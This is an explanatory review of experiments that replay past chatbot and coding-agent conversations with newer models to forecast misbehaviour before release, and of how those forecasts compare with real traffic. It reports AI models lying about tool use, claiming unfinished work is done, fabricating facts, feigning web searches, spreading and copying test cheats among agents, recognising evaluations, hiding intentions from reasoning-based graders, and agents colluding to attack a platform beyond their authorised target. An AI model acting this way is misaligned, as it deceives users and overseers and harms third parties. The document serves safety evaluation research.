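A continuation evaluation can't show how often a model will misbehave in use, because the evaluators chose the situations. Conversations between users and a company's released model are a more representative source of prefixes. In June 2026 OpenAI published the results of replaying such conversations with newer models. It used the replays to forecast how often the new models would misbehave, then compared the forecasts with real traffic after release. Few other experiments on off-policy prefixes include such a check.

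### Replaying one model's conversations with another

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe five steps for a new model $X$ and an older model $Y$:

1. Pick user messages at random from recent conversations with $Y$. Keep each conversation up to and including the chosen message, and discard the rest.
2. Have $X$ write the next reply.
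3. Search the new replies for kinds of misconduct that nobody is tracking yet.
4. Fix a grading prompt for each kind of misconduct, and count the share of replies that the grader flags.
5. After release, run the same graders on real conversations with $X$ and compare the rates.

Let $D_Y$ be the distribution of prefixes from conversations with $Y$. The forecast rate for misconduct of category $c$ is

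$$r_c(X\to Y)=\Pr_{h\sim D_Y,\;a\sim X(\cdot\mid h)}\big[\text{the grader flags reply }a\text{ for }c\big]$$

The arrow points from the model that writes the reply to the model whose conversations supply the prefixes. A perfect forecast equals $r_c(X)$, the rate at which the same grader flags $X$'s replies in real use.

These prefixes are less artificial than a written script because the user's messages are real. If the chosen message opens its conversation, the prefix contains no earlier replies, and $X$ could have received exactly the same prefix. If the message comes later, the prefix includes replies from $Y$, which are off-policy for $X$, and the user's reactions to them. A conversation with $X$ might have gone differently by that point.

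### How well the forecasts did

Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, with identifying details removed. The conversations came from deployments of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, all in versions that reason before answering. The forecasts cover the last three models. They used GPT-5 as a grader to check for 20 kinds of misconduct. Eleven were kinds of harmful content, such as hate or encouraging delusions, and most of the rest were forms of deception.

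Only the GPT-5.4 forecasts were blind. The team registered a first set before the model's release, improved the simulation afterwards, and registered a second set on April 20, one day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The forecasts for the two earlier models were retrospective.

Across the 60 pairs of category and release, the forecast and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. The median forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5, according to OpenAI's project summary, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026). A high correlation is easy to get here, because some kinds of misconduct are a hundred times as common as others and mostly stay that way from one model to the next. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for reusing GPT-5.2's rates as the forecast.

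Predicting the direction of change is harder. The team compared the simulation's predictions with those from OpenAI's usual test, a set of difficult prompts from real conversations in which earlier models had gone wrong. That test covers only nine categories of disallowed content. When the real rate in a category changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases (92%) and the difficult prompts in 7 (54%). Three of the six misses for the difficult prompts were on extremism, where every model had passed every prompt, so the scores couldn't show a change. With smaller changes included, the simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and the difficult prompts in 16.

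The simulation predicts direction by comparing the two models' simulated rates. An error that affects both rates equally cancels out, so direction is easier to predict correctly than the rate itself.

### The forecast it failed to beat

Williams and colleagues had also predicted that the simulation would beat a much cheaper forecast, which assumes that each rate will stay where it was for the previous model. They scored a forecast $p$ against the observed rate $\hat\theta$ with the negative log-likelihood per reply, where lower is better:

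$$-\big[\hat\theta\log p+(1-\hat\theta)\log(1-p)\big]$$

The simulation scored better in 11 of 20 categories, but its average was slightly worse, and the test gave no support to the hypothesis ($p=0.66$). Some of the rates, per 100,000 replies, show why:

| Category | GPT-5.2, real | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
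| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Claiming unfinished work is complete | 256.0 | 281.2 | 259.1 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Lying about tools more than tripled, and the simulation predicted the new rate almost exactly. But it predicted that fabricated facts would fall by half, and they rose. Because the score gives most weight to common misconduct, this error alone put the simulation behind on average.

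The simulation had a smaller error than assuming no change in 8 of the 11 categories where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and in 3 of the other 9. Williams and colleagues take this as a sign that the simulation works best where it matters most. But the comparison favours the simulation in the first group, because assuming no change is by definition off by a factor of at least 1.5 there. A developer also can't tell before release which group a category will fall into. The simulation seems most useful as a warning of large jumps, alongside the old rates.

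### Errors from prefixes and errors from the environment

A wrong forecast can have two sources. The old prefixes may differ from those that the new model meets, or the simulation may run the model differently from the live product. After release, the developer can tell these apart by replaying $X$ on prefixes from its own real conversations:

$$\frac{r_c(X\to Y)}{r_c(X)}=\underbrace{\frac{r_c(X\to Y)}{r_c(X\to X)}}_{\text{prefixes}}\times\underbrace{\frac{r_c(X\to X)}{r_c(X)}}_{\text{environment}}$$

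In the first ratio, only the source of the prefixes changes. In the second, the prefixes come from the same deployment, so a departure from 1 points to the simulation, for example different sampling software or tools that respond unrealistically. The two errors can also cancel out. If old prefixes halve a rate and the simulated environment doubles it, the forecast will look accurate despite both errors.

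For GPT-5.4, the largest errors came mostly from the environment. With a perfect environment, the worst error in any category would have been a factor of about 2.5.

That figure is some of the best evidence that off-policy prefixes can support a forecast. It includes the effects of both a different mix of conversations and a different response to another model's text, which together changed no rate by more than a factor of about 2.5. However, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 belong to the same series and may write alike. Some prefixes also contained no earlier replies, and a larger share of these would have made the test easier.

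The forecast was furthest off for calculator hacking, which first appeared in GPT-5.1. The model uses its browser tool to do arithmetic while acting as if it had searched the web. The simulation forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.4, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. The simulation also predicted a fall from GPT-5.2's rate of 11.0, but the rate tripled.

If prefixes account for a factor of at most 2.5, the environment must account for a factor of at least 8. Williams and colleagues suspect that the simulation's sampling software differed from ChatGPT's, and they have since fixed this. They don't identify which difference mattered. A behaviour that consists of a tool call may be especially sensitive to how the simulation presents its tools.

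A developer can measure the environment error for the old model before the new one is released, which suggests a correction:

$$\hat r_c(X)=r_c(X\to Y)\times\frac{r_c(Y)}{r_c(Y\to Y)}$$

For harassment, GPT-5.2 had a simulated rate of 37.6 and a real rate of 56.0. Scaling the GPT-5.4 forecast of 36.5 by the same ratio gives 54.4, much closer to the real 63.4. But across the nine categories with published figures, this correction makes the forecast worse about as often as it improves it. Many of these rates are based on few cases, and the environment error may differ between models.

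The age of the prefixes matters too. In a typical category, the rate varied more while one model was in use than between successive models, perhaps because OpenAI updated the system prompt during that time. Williams and colleagues drew prefixes from a long period and later concluded that the most recent ones might have worked better.

OpenAI has also used the method before a release. Its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) warns of "sometimes significant biases", because GPT-5.4 behaved differently in replays than in real use. The replays suggested that GPT-5.5 would fabricate facts more often, but OpenAI suspected that its privacy filter was causing false alarms. thezvi, in *GPT 5.5*, objected that a developer who hasn't had time to investigate such a flaw has to assume the worst. The GPT-5.4 results support that view, since the replays had badly underestimated how often that model would fabricate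 facts.

### Finding new misconduct and avoiding recognition

Replays can also reveal misconduct that nobody was looking for. Williams and colleagues ran their automated search on simulated GPT-5.1 conversations and found that it would have caught calculator hacking before release. Calculator hacking was the only new kind of misalignment they know of in ChatGPT traffic during the period, so the result rests on one case. It was also fairly common, and the search might miss rarer behaviour.

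Real prefixes should also make it harder for a model to recognise a test. When the team asked GPT-5.2 to classify whole conversations, it labelled 5.4% of real ones and 5.1% of simulated ones as evaluations. For each type of conventional test, including coding benchmarks and tests for scheming, the figure was at least 98.9%.

But in this experiment GPT-5.2 continued conversations from its own deployment, so the result is weak evidence about whether a new model would detect that its predecessor wrote the earlier replies. In Wang and colleagues' tests, Claude Opus 4.5 rarely detected insertions in earlier turns. That is mildly reassuring, but the model had written the inserted passages itself.

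### Simulating tools for coding agents

Replaying an agent is harder than replaying a chat. A coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls, and their results depend on files and services that have changed since the original run. Giving an unreleased model access to live systems could also cause the harm the test is meant to forecast.

Williams and colleagues therefore had a second language model invent the tools' responses. They tested this on about 120,000 runs from OpenAI employees' use of Codex, its coding agent. GPT-5.4 had produced the original runs, and GPT-5.5 wrote the new continuations. The simulator could draw on

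- the rest of the original run, so that it could repeat the real result when the new model made the same call;
- the code as it stood at the time, in a sealed copy where it could execute commands;
- a database of earlier tool calls and their results;
- read-only access to network services.

To measure realism, the team showed another model a real and a simulated continuation of the same prefix and asked which was real. It picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of these aids and 49.5% when the simulator had all of them. A rate of 50% would mean it couldn't tell them apart.

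Responses that fooled the judge may still have been wrong. A made-up file listing can look real, and the judge and the simulator were both based on GPT-5.4. The original run is also least helpful when the new model does something its predecessor never did, which is when a developer most needs an accurate simulation.

In a second check, GPT-5.4 replayed its own runs with simulated tools, and its rates of misconduct were close to those in real internal use. This supports the simulated environment but doesn't test the effect of using another model's prefixes, because both cases used GPT-5.4's own prefixes. The published rates for GPT-5.5 are forecasts, with no comparison to its later internal use.

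The system card reports a related test with prefixes from GPT-5.4 and an unfinished version of GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 misbehaved slightly more often in several categories, mostly in minor ways, such as acting when the user had only asked a question. Misbehaviour at the second-highest severity level occurred in 0.01% of cases for both models, and none occurred at the highest level.

### Replaying public conversations

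Outside researchers can't access private ChatGPT logs, but they can use WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its users got free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in return for letting the organisers publish their chats. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of these conversations with GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 to forecast how often each model would misbehave in deployment. The forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private conversations. The WildChat forecasts were also right about which of two models would misbehave less in 63.9% of comparisons, compared with 50% for guessing.

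Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, extended the test to five models. The correlation between WildChat and real rates was 0.65, and 95% of forecasts were within a factor of about 11. GPT-5.1 showed calculator hacking at a similar rate in the replayed conversations and in real use, although those conversations came from models that predate the behaviour. So a new model can show a kind of misconduct even if the prefix doesn't contain it and came from a model that wasn't prone to it.

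The forecasts were much worse in six categories that Sheahan and Carroll link to agent-like work, including lying about tools and claiming to work in the background. Raw errors in these categories were about 37 times as large as in the others. About 67% of the sampled WildChat conversations had no more than two user messages, so WildChat is a better test of whether old user requests are still useful than of whether long stretches of another model's text are useful.

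Grading without the models' reasoning, as an outside researcher would usually have to, raised the average error on misalignment categories only from 3.6 to 4.0 times. Errors in forecasts of concealed uncertainty grew most, by roughly three times.

### What the check against real traffic leaves untested

The same grader scores both the forecast and the check, so agreement between them doesn't show that either rate is right. Suppose a model lies in 10 of every 100,000 replies, and the grader catches all of those but also flags 10 honest replies. The forecast and the check would both report 20 lies per 100,000, and the forecast would look perfect even though half the cases were false alarms. Graders that rely on a model's written reasoning could also miss deception in both the forecast and the check if a future model leaves its intentions out of that reasoning.

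The ChatGPT results also cover a limited range of use. Williams and colleagues included only users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They excluded temporary chats, business accounts, Codex, conversations with attached files, and traffic from developers who build on OpenAI's models. A model outside the GPT-5 series, or one with new tools, could differ more from its predecessor and lead users to ask for different things.

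Each replay regenerates only one reply. In preliminary tests, regenerating several turns didn't noticeably improve the forecasts, but it might for long tasks, where effects such as self-conditioning can build up. The method also can't forecast very rare misconduct. OpenAI puts the limit at about one case in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of one million.

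### Situations missing from old conversations

A larger sample of old conversations helps forecast rare behaviour only if those conversations could have contained the situation that triggers it. Long agent runs can reach situations that no earlier model created, and reweighting old prefixes can't add them.

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an outside evaluator, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents meant to be isolated had communicated with one another and that about 700 joined the attack. Many had been given tasks that were impossible to complete as intended, and their transcripts often ran to many millions of tokens. Among 533 agents that were in contact before the attack, over 90% joined once it was under way. Regenerating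 a single reply from an isolated agent's history would not put a model in contact with other agents during an attack. METR relied heavily on AI agents to read the transcripts, and it could not establish how much the other agents' example contributed.

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) provides controlled evidence on this point. Agents received programming problems with a faulty test that they could pass only by cheating, which their instructions forbade. In the main model tested, 7% of agents cheated when working alone. In teams, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4% of those who had seen only honest work. The model's weights were the same in every condition. As a hypothetical example, if the replayed conversations contained only honest work but 20% of deployed agents saw an accepted cheat, the forecast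 cheating rate would be 4% and the actual rate 22%.

The effect of seeing an accepted cheat also carried over to a new problem in the same conversation, with no teammate's work in view. On that problem, 70% of agents who had seen one cheated, compared with 32% of those who had not. In one comparison, 48 of 84 agents copied a cheat that another agent had written, but only 11 of 84 copied one written by the experimenters, so a handwritten script would have understated the effect. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments and used only programming tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, even with an accepted cheat in view.

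To test such situations before they occur in use, developers have to construct them. After the July incident, OpenAI built a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the incident, did so in 48% of cases without its production safeguards, and the later GPT-6 Astra did so in none.
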